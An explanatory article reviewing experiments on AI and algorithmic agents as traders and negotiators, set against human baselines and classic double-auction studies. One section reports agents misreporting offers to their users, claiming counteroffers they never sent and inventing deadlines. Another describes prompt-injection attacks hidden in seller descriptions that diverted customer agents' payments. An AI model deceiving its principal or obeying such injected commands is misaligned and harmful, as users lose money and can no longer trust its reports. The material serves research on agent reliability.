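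Saxena and colleagues suggest that only models of middling ability produce bubbles, because weak models can't work out an accelerating trend and strong ones calculate that the share is worth 60. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning. More reasoning made this model's markets worse, though it may have made the agents better at predicting one another.

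Following a trend makes sense only in some markets. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two versions of the forecasting task, again with six agents and 50 periods. High forecasts push the price up in the first version, as with shares, and down in the second, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more wheat. In earlier experiments, people followed trends in the first market but not in the second, and both models did the same. In the share market, GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. In the farming market, people settled near the right price within about 10 periods, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25.

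The agents' strategies were again less varied than people's. Their behaviour also depended on a technical setting, the number of their own past answers they could see. GPT-4 settled on a stable price when it could see its last three, but not when it could see only the latest.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that an agent's explanation can contradict its forecast. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when an agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to rise further. The cut probably came from randomness in the model's output, which the researchers had set high. Explanations still carry some information, since Ouyang and Sui found that agents whose notes favoured buying were more likely to buy.

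### Why the results conflict

Telling agents what the share is worth does not seem to explain why they did better in some studies than in others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about six times worse in the study that stated the value, and three models in the forecasting task arrived at 60 without any help. Other differences between the studies must have mattered more, such as Ouyang and Sui's prompt, which showed agents only the last three periods of prices. Nobody has changed these details one at a time, so it remains unclear which of them caused the gap.

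Results also depend on whether the traders are all copies of one model. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models into the same market, and one of three runs produced a bubble. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with one agent from each of six models. About half the markets had a bubble, although only two of the models produced bubbles on their own. In six of the markets, the price was fairly stable for 25 periods before it rose sharply. In Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, the error was often between the two models' individual errors, but sometimes it was as large as the worse model's.

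The better models fail to steady these markets because they adapt. Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast, and it made smaller errors for its principal, earning 536 points per period compared with 388 for its Qwen rivals, but it also made the bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and slowed the bubbles, but earned only 320 points, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its market.

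Mixing models can't explain the whole conflict, because the studies also disagree about markets with only one model. Model generation explains more of it. Llama's typical error fell from 10.7 to 0.2 between versions 3.1 and 3.3, and Gemini's fell similarly between 2.0 Flash and the newer 2.5 Flash Lite. But Claude 3.7 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5, and in the forecasting task o3 produced a bubble every time, while the older GPT-4o mini never did.

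Newer models may also have been trained on text about the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to identify the study or its main result from the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini got at least one of them right. These are also the three models that priced the share correctly. Gemini 3 Flash referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions. Saxena and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains their results, since no model could report how high prices went in the human bubbles. o3 also recognised the experiment but still produced bubbles. Still, the three models might do worse in a market that nobody has written about.

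Some of the disagreement is only about how to define a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any price above the fundamental value of 14, while Saxena and colleagues require five times the fundamental value, which here means a price above 70. The models' typical errors in the table are all far too small to reach that threshold.

### Traders that learn from profits

Reinforcement-learning traders can trade badly too. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulated markets for ten US shares, where the traders' own orders move prices. In each market, one, two or five traders learned how much of their money to put into a single share. Gufler and colleagues compared them with a rational benchmark, a trader who knows exactly how prices form and how much its own orders move them.

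A single learning trader with wealth equal to 1% of the share's market value earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the benchmark. With five learning traders whose combined wealth was 10% of market value, the benchmark returned 1.2% and, judging by the figures, the traders lost about 1.8%. They would have done better to leave all their money in the riskless asset.

Gufler and colleagues trace much of this to the way the traders learn. During training, each trader tries out random portfolios, and its orders move the price, so the others can't tell whether a profit came from a good decision or from a rival's experiment. To test this, Gufler and colleagues trained one trader alongside rational traders, then had it trade against the same kind of learning rivals as before. In the market with five traders and 10% of the wealth, its returns were 2.8% higher. A firm could avoid some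 of this by training its agent in a simulation first, but the agent would still have to cope with rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones.

This study has no human baseline. A person would also fall short of a trader who knows exactly how prices form, and might well do worse than 3.7%.

### Do the agents err less than people?

Comparisons with people mostly support the premise that language-model agents err no more than the humans they replace. All six models that Henning and colleagues tested kept prices closer to the fundamental value than people did. In the forecasting task, 12 of the 15 models overpriced the share less on average than the human markets did. The exceptions were Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think and o3-mini, and the last two overpriced the share more than twice as much as people did.

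These errors are in the market price, but the premise is about individual decisions. Saxena and colleagues also tested whether each forecaster was biased, and by this measure ten of the 15 models did worse than people. 69% of the people failed the test, as did 87% of the agents that ran on R1-Llama, a small model whose prices were only 2% too high on average. The test probably makes the models look worse than they are, because even a tiny bias is easy to detect when prices barely move. The average size of the error per decision, measured at the same prices for both groups, would be more useful than either figure.

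The people in the trading experiment were students, university staff and online participants, so beating them doesn't mean that an agent would beat a professional trader. An average over many models is also a poor guide for a firm, which uses a particular model with a particular prompt. A firm that chose GPT-4o because of its error of 0.9 in one study would have got an error of 5.3 under the conditions of the other.

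## Mistakes agents make when bargaining and shopping for people

In the asset markets, every trader wanted money, and the experimenters knew what a share was worth. Shopping is harder to judge, because an agent that knows only some of its principal's wishes may search and bargain well and still buy the wrong thing. This is an error of representation, meaning that the agent pursues something other than what its principal wants.

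An AI agent can overpay because its user gave it a high budget. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes an experiment in which buyer agents were told to get the best possible deal and keep their budgets secret. But the agents revealed their budgets when the seller's agent asked, and those with high budgets accepted as soon as the price came within the limit. Users with high budgets paid about 10% more for the same products than users with low ones.

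A user may never notice such an error. If she sets a limit of £300 for a gas grill and gets one for £295, she sees that the agent stayed within her budget, but she doesn't see that the seller would have taken £260. (A person shopping with someone else's money might also stop haggling at £295, so the example doesn't show that agents are worse.)

An agent may also serve someone other than the user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may reflect. An agent that steers its user towards an advertiser's grill may be serving the advertiser without making any error in reasoning.

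### People and agents in the same bargaining game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents directly with people in a trading game. Google DeepMind led the study, which appeared at a conference in March 2026. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns to propose a swap, such as nine blue chips for nine red ones, and the other two decide simultaneously whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. The game ends after each player has made three proposals.

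Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people online to play two games each in groups of three, and paid them their gains from one game as a bonus. They then repeated the games with the same chips and values, using groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents. Each group contained only one type of player.

The Bayesian agent is a program written for this game. It assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, given the chance that someone will accept. It updates these probabilities after each response. If a player refuses to give one blue chip for one green, for example, the program rules out every value below 50 cents for that player's blue chips.

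The table shows the surplus that each type of group achieved, as a percentage of the largest surplus possible without making anyone worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |

The differences between GPT-4o and people are small enough to be due to chance. Prompting the model to draft several proposals and then choose among them made little difference. The Bayesian agents benefited from assuming that other players accept any trade with a positive gain, which was true because the other players were copies of the same program. They might not have this advantage against people, who may refuse a lopsided offer even if they would gain from it.

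GPT-4o and people achieved similar surpluses in different ways. In the three-colour game, people earned an average of $1.21 from each accepted proposal they made, while GPT-4o agents earned $0.44 and Bayesian agents $3.17. People typically offered about one chip for each chip they wanted, whereas GPT-4o offered almost 1.8 in its accepted proposals. GPT-4o agents usually accepted each other's generous offers. People rejected each other's proposals more often, and Bayesian agents did so most often.

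A generous agent can increase the group's surplus while leaving its own principal worse off. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben. If Ann's agent swaps one blue chip for one green, Ann gains 30 cents and Ben gains 40. If it offers two blue chips for the green one, Ann gains only 10 cents and Ben gains $1.30. The second trade is better by the measure in the table because the total gain doubles from 70 cents to $1.40.

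If Ann's agent were in a group of GPT-4o agents, she would probably get some of this back from the others' generous offers. She could not count on that if her agent faced Bayesian agents or people who bargain hard. The study doesn't show how much she would lose, because it never mixed the groups.

Some proposals were plainly errors. In the two-colour game, Gemini agents lost an average of 31 cents on the proposals they made that were accepted, although their prompt included an instruction not to propose trades that lose money.

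Qian and colleagues also checked whether players later had reason to regret a trade. GPT-4o agents often committed their chips early and then couldn't take a better offer. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue and gained $1.80, then had too few red chips left for a $2.00 trade on the next turn. People often passed up better trades they could still have made. These judgements rely on hindsight, so some of the regretted decisions may have been sensible at the time.

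This study has a proper human baseline, though the people in it were strangers with little practice at the game. One of the two language models got about as good a result for the group as these people did, and the other got a worse one.

### What a stronger model was worth

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

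Those deals came from one of four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel. Two of the markets, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which model represented them.

With Opus as their agent, participants each completed about two more deals than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in fewer than six deals per market. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each more than a tenth of the average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that, because the agents chose whom to trade with, the estimates of these price differences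 may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. Anthropic cites *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) on how model size affects negotiation. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents.

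Anthropic concluded that the people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But the average could be near the middle even if some deals were unfair to one side and some to the other. Participants also ranked the results of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

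That split could easily be due to chance. But with only 28 people, the true share who prefer Opus, the stronger model, could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to almost 80%, so the survey doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. But participants saw the results of all four markets, while a real customer would see only one and have less chance of noticing a difference.

The clearest error an agent made in representing its principal was buying him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very accurately, but it had apparently not learned from a short interview that he didn't need another one.

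Project Deal has no human baseline, because no employees haggled over the same goods themselves. Haiku got worse deals than Opus, but people might have done worse than either. Most participants were happy with the service, and 46% would pay for something like it. Paying could be reasonable even if they would get better prices by haggling themselves.

### Too many options and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that most agents don't request many more quotes than a person would, although Shahidi and colleagues expect them to. The researchers built a simulated market at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents searched a directory, exchanged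 messages with businesses, received offers and paid.

The scoring valued a purchase that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase at nothing. For example, a customer might want live music and a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average. If her agent buys the plate for $11 from a restaurant with live music, she gets $22 of value and gains $11. If the restaurant has no live music, she is scored as losing the full $11, even though most real diners would still enjoy the flautas.

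When the agents had to write their own search queries, those using models from the large companies did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the features. When they received the three best matches automatically, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so they could choose well from a good shortlist.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The strict scoring exaggerates these losses, because each bad purchase both loses the gain and wastes the price. If all purchases had been right before, about a third of them going wrong would be enough to cause a 65% fall. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini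 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this did not improve its results.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time across models, and they rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some tests. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer, choosing the first contractor's 60% of the time and the third's 13%. By comparison, a business's position in the search results hardly mattered to the leading models.

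An agent that takes the first offer does its customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it makes an error if a better one would have arrived a moment later. A business that can rely on agents to take the first offer gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its price. People also stop searching too early, but this is more reasonable for them because each further phone call takes time.

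### Sellers who try to manipulate the agent

Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used old sales tricks, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which hides commands in text an agent reads so that the agent mistakes them for instructions from its user or developer. One description included an order for customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. A stronger version was disguised as an emergency message and included claims that rivals were closed or under investigation.

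Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business when the agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

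Bansal and colleagues compared agents with computed benchmarks, such as the best possible purchases, rather than with people, so their results show that agents err but not whether they err more than people. Fake reviews exist because they work on human shoppers, and someone who reads that a rival restaurant has an *E. coli* outbreak might well avoid it. But a person who saw the plain command in a restaurant's description would probably find it strange and ignore it, so an agent that obeys it has a weakness that few people share.

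### How people's own traits affect their agents

An agent's results may also depend on who instructs it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a strategy for an agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Without a deal, neither got any of it. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won. A separate group of people bargained over the same car themselves.

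Participants' characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and the content of their instructions accounted for 63%. The two figures overlap because people's characteristics influence what they write. Everyone had the same goal, so personality should hardly have mattered if the agents had represented people perfectly. The agents had no information about participants' gender or personality, so these must have affected the results through the instructions. Some of the effects were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

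Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal. Bargaining through an agent instead of in person could hurt a shrewd negotiator who writes vague instructions and help a shy person who writes clearly.

This study does have a human baseline, and outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. That doesn't mean agents made more errors, since an uneven split leaves the total surplus unchanged. The total falls only when a negotiation fails, so comparing how much surplus agents and people waste would require comparing how often their negotiations end without a deal.

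Project Deal seems to contradict the finding that instructions matter so much, and Anthropic acknowledges the tension with Imas and colleagues' results. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had also set higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for it did not pay less. The results may differ because Anthropic looked only at whether people asked for aggressive tactics, in a market among colleagues, whereas participants in the car experiment wrote whole strategies and could revise them after each test. Agents may respond more to a specific rule, such as when to make the next concession, than to a general instruction like "negotiate hard."

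### Agents that misinform their own users

In both experiments, people instructed the agent and then left it alone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that such research leaves out how much control users keep. A user who stays in touch with her agent could correct it, as long as it tells her the truth.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models and seven games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. In some, the agent received its user's preferences in writing and worked alone. In others, it had to ask the user for her preferences, could consult her at any time and needed her consent to the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

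Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but they misreported something to the user in 13% of games. For instance, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or leave out an important alternative. Other agents claimed to have sent counteroffers they hadn't, or pressed the user to decide quickly when there was no deadline.

Agents with a user also misrepresented her position to the other side more often. One simulated user called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to treat it as a minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Such overstatements occurred in 3% of negotiations without a user and 17% of those with one.

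Misreporting was almost unrelated to how much the user earned. Users therefore can't infer from a good result that their agent was honest, and even those who approve every deal may be doing so based on false information. Human brokers mislead their clients too, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how often people do so in these games. They also used another GPT-5.6 model to detect the misreporting, which might have favoured the GPT-5.6 agents.

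### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

These findings may be out of date, because models improve quickly. The bargaining game used models from 2024, and Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal used models from 2025 or earlier. Pan and colleagues' tests include several models from 2026, and the best of them misreported very rarely.

| Model | Games in which the agent misreported to its user (%) |
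|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 |

Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, also did worst here. It is the only model here from 2025, but it is small as well as older, so its age may not be the reason. Qwen3.7 Plus did no better than the previous version, Qwen3.6 Plus.

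Newer models have also improved more on some mistakes than on others. In Magentic Marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation far better than the older GPT-4o, but both always took the first offer in some tests. Qian and colleagues also tried o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the chip game. These smaller models were released after GPT-4o but created less surplus, and about 90% of their proposals swapped a single chip for another. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference in the car negotiations, where much depended on the instructions.

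In bargaining, some of the benefit of a better model comes at the expense of the other side. Anthropic estimates that a seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gets $2.68 more from the buyer for the same item, and a buyer who makes the same switch pays $2.45 less. If everyone switched, the average price would rise by only 23 cents, so people would benefit mainly if the better agents found trades that the weaker ones had missed.

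## Whether a market corrects its traders' errors

Errors in a market can destroy surplus as well as redistribute it, as when Cal's agent overpaid for a bicycle. The double auction is a good way to test whether fewer errors make a market better, because the experimenter sets every trader's value or cost and so knows the largest possible surplus.

### Smith's classroom markets

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported on ten markets, most of them made up of undergraduates. Each buyer received a card with the highest price they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody else saw the card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and shout a bid or an ask, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The pair then dropped out. When offers no longer led to trades, Smith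 called once or twice for final offers and closed the period. Everyone then started a new period with the same card.

In the first market, the 11 buyers' limits ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the 11 sellers' limits covered the same range. Six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at $2.00, so this is the competitive equilibrium price. None of the students could have worked out that price from their own card. In the first period they made five trades at an average of $1.80, and in the fifth they made six at an average of $2.03.

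Smith measured price dispersion as the typical gap between trade prices and the equilibrium price. Over the five periods, it fell from 11.8% of the equilibrium price to 3.5%, or from about 24 cents to 7 cents.

The trading rules affected the results. When Smith let only sellers quote prices, the market showed the weakest tendency towards equilibrium of the ten, and after the first period prices stayed below equilibrium, at the sellers' expense. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, people walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices in that experiment were volatile and traders realised only part of the available surplus. Agents that haggle over second-hand goods, as in Project Deal, trade in a market more like Chamberlin's than Smith's.

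### Traders that bid at random

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a course on trading programs that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash, which the press blamed on program trading. Twelve students first traded by hand in a market with an equilibrium price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. When the students then wrote programs to trade for them, prices settled in the same range but fluctuated more.

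The students wanted to compete against a program of Sunder's, so he and his collaborator Dan Gode wrote a one-line program. As a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and the unit's value to it. As a seller, it offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200. It did not remember, learn or try to maximise profit. A market of 12 copies reached an allocative efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students' market.

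Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that could explain this and found none. They named the programs "zero-intelligence" traders and concluded, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. The programs' individual decisions were terrible. A buyer with a value of $150 might bid $149 when $85 would have been enough. But an error like this mostly moves money from one trader to another, as when Ann's agent overpaid for her bicycle.

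### Why random bidding wastes so little

A market can lose surplus because traders make deals at a loss, because they miss profitable deals, or because the wrong traders make the deals. Gode and Sunder's programs could not trade at a loss, so their markets could lose surplus only in the other two ways.

Repeated bidding recovers most of the deals that traders miss in a single round. Suppose a bicycle is worth £100 to Ann and nothing to its owner, and both quote random amounts between £0 and £100. Ann's bid is at least as high as the owner's ask half the time, so a single round produces half the possible surplus on average. If they keep quoting until they agree, the chance that they still haven't traded halves with every round and is 3% after five.

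When bids are random, the bicycle can go to someone who values it less than Ann does. Suppose it is worth £100 to Ann, she and a large crowd each submit one random bid no higher than their own valuation, and the highest bid wins. If the bicycle is worth £50 to everyone in the crowd, their best bid will be close to £50. Ann wins half the time, so the average surplus is £75. If it is worth £90 to the crowd, Ann wins only one time in ten, but only £10 is lost when someone else gets it, so the average is £91. If it is worth £10 to them, £90 is lost when Ann is outbid, but that happens only one time in ten, so the average is again £91.

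If the crowd's value is a share β of Ann's, average efficiency is 1 − β + β², which never falls below 75%. Sunder gives the same minimum for this type of auction, and a minimum of 81% for a double auction in which all traders quote before the highest bid is matched with the lowest ask.

### What random traders get wrong

An efficient market can still have very inaccurate prices. Gjerstad and Shachat compared simulations of zero-intelligence traders, which make random offers, with markets of people. In a typical trading period, prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 with the random traders and 1.70 with people. The random traders do not improve from one period to the next because they have no memory.

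*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price of random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price, by a predictable amount, when supply and demand are not symmetric. One of Smith's other markets is an extreme example. Every seller had a limit of $3.10, and there were more than enough sellers at that price, so $3.10 was the equilibrium. Random sellers would ask for $3.10 or more, so their average price would be too high, however often they traded.

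Smith's students also traded above $3.10, still paying an average of $3.32 in the fourth period. But when Smith later repeated the design with cash payments, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10. Unlike random traders, people can learn to trade at that price if they have a reason to.

Gjerstad and Shachat make the more basic objection that the ban on losses is not a market rule. An exchange can check that a buyer has enough money, but it can't know what the good is worth to her, so it can't stop her from paying more than that. The ban is therefore a minimal form of rationality in the trader. When Gode and Sunder removed it, prices varied far more, and Gjerstad and Shachat point out that the market was no longer efficient.

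This matters for AI agents because they can misjudge what their principals want, and a double auction can make up for bad bidding but not for such errors of representation. The auction still works well when an agent knows a bicycle is worth £50 to Cal and bids at random below that. It doesn't protect Cal, or Ben, when the agent believes the bicycle is worth £80 to Cal.

Gode and Sunder's result also depends on the trading rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, which replicated their simulations, traces the results to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. Traders in these markets also could not resell what they bought, which rules out the speculation behind the bubbles in the asset experiments.

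### Programs that learn a little

A little learning is enough to improve the prices. Cliff and Bruten gave random traders an elementary form of machine learning. These zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP) traders produced results much closer to those of people than purely random traders did.

Gjerstad and Shachat describe another simple program, which Gjerstad developed from earlier work with John Dickhaut. Its sellers estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible ask, based on which past asks and bids traders accepted, and choose the ask with the highest expected profit. Buyers do the same with bids. Prices in these markets had a standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as in markets with human traders. Prices also converged when the program played the sellers and people played the buyers.

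In 2001, researchers at IBM had people compete against trading programs in the same double auctions, and the programs earned more. The programs were improved versions of ZIP and of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's program. Much of their extra profit probably came from the people they traded with, because total surplus in such markets is usually close to the maximum anyway. A program can therefore trade better than a person without increasing the total surplus.

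Some biases may also do little harm. Sunder describes double auctions for assets of uncertain value in which some traders updated their beliefs correctly and others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. The markets converged to the same equilibrium with either type of trader, so replacing the biased traders with unbiased ones would not have changed the final price.

### Language models in Smith's first market

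Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran Smith's first market with language-model agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They kept Smith's price limits for the 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and filled each market with copies of a single model, either GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran ten markets per model, with five rounds in each.

The agents took turns in random order. On its turn, an agent saw its own limit, the highest bid, the lowest ask and a record of earlier offers. It could accept the best offer from the other side, improve on the best offer from its own side, or do nothing. The round lasted at most 300 turns.

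The largest possible surplus is $7.50. To reach it, the buyers with the highest values must buy from the sellers with the lowest costs:

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 33% |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 | 60% |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 | 80% |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 | 93% |
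| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 | 100% |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 | $7.50 | 100% |

A market in which only the three best-placed pairs trade therefore still produces $6.00, or 80% of the maximum, although half of the equilibrium trades are missing. The sixth trade adds nothing. (It doesn't matter which of these buyers trades with which seller, because the total is the sum of the buyers' values minus the sum of the sellers' costs.)

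None of the models did as well as Smith's students:

| Traders | Trades, final round | Average price, final round | Price dispersion, final round | Efficiency, final round | Efficiency, average of five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% | 53% |
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported | not reported |

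GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, did best and was the only one to improve fairly steadily. Its efficiency rose from 79% in the first round to 91% in the last, and its price dispersion fell from 27.6% to 11.7%. The other two fluctuated. Gemini's efficiency was highest in the first round, at 83%, and GPT-5.4's fell to 36% in the fourth.

Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. It included only one pair of models from the same family, and those two may differ in more than size. Still, the result shows that a firm can't assume a more capable model will produce a better market.

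### Trades that never happened

Agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually accepted an offer only when the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask had almost closed. Closing a gap of $1.00 this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round, so rounds often ended before agents had made trades that would have benefited both sides.

Suppose a buyer with a value of $3.25 sees a bid of $1.75 and an ask of $2.25. She gains $1.00 if she accepts the ask. If she bids $1.76 instead, she gains $1.49 if a seller accepts. She might still be able to accept the $2.25 ask later, but another buyer may take it first or the round may end. With 22 agents and 300 turns, each agent gets about 14 turns on average if nobody trades.

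A one-cent step can be sensible for the agent that takes it, since it risks little and keeps almost all of the potential profit. But if nearly all agents do this, few trades happen. GPT-5.4 agents made about three trades per round on average, so at least half of the six best-placed buyers typically made no trade. Those buyers would have done better for their principals by accepting a slightly worse price.

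GPT-5.4 agents didn't always bargain hard, though. Once one side of the market had made the first offer of an experiment, the other side almost always opened at its own limit, which would give away all its profit. For instance, a buyer with a value of $2.50 might open by bidding $2.50. These agents could open this generously and still be far too stubborn afterwards.

Gemini agents accepted offers more readily, at an average gap of about 50 cents. Struski and colleagues could also read Gemini's reasoning, which contained more words about strategy and maximising before the agents made small improvements, and more about urgency and securing a deal before they accepted an offer. If the stated reasons are the real ones, these agents thought first about profit and later about missing a deal.

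### Trades between the wrong agents

Missing trades explain only part of the lost surplus. Given how many trades GPT-5.4 agents made in each round, average efficiency could have reached 79% if the best-placed buyers and sellers had made those trades, but it was 53%. So of the 47 percentage points lost, at least 21 were due to missing trades and up to 26 to trades by the wrong agents.

Gemini agents probably lost more efficiency from the wrong agents trading than from too few trades. They made enough trades to reach an efficiency of up to 93% but achieved only 70%. GPT-5.4 mini agents made enough trades to reach almost 100%, so nearly all of their 13-point loss came from the wrong agents trading.

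Inaccurate prices probably explain much of this. In Gemini's final round, prices were typically 56 cents away from $2.00. At a price of $1.44, buyers with values of $1.50 and $1.75 can buy at a profit, although they would buy nothing in equilibrium. If one of them takes a unit that would have gone to the $3.00 buyer, the market loses more than a dollar of surplus. Price dispersion by itself only changes how traders divide the surplus, but it reduces the total when it lets in traders who displace others with more to gain from trading.

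The GPT-5.4 mini markets also favoured sellers. More than 90% of sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, whereas nearly 40% of buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. The average price was above $2.00 in every round, even though supply and demand were symmetric. This difference in behaviour would have cost the buyers' principals money. It is also a reason not to treat every high price as a sign of collusion.

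### Is the comparison with Smith's students fair?

Struski and colleagues report no efficiency figure for the students, but Smith's records are detailed enough to calculate it for two periods. In the fifth period, the students made six trades, all between the six buyers and six sellers who would trade in equilibrium, so efficiency was 100%. In the fourth period, they made seven trades, one more than in equilibrium. Since all prices were between $1.70 and $2.25, the extra traders must have been the buyer with a $1.75 limit and the seller with a $2.25 limit, provided everyone kept to their limits. Surplus was then $7.00, or 93% of the maximum.

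GPT-5.4 mini scored 89% and 91% in the same two rounds, so its gap to the students was only four points in one and nine in the other. The other two models were far behind.

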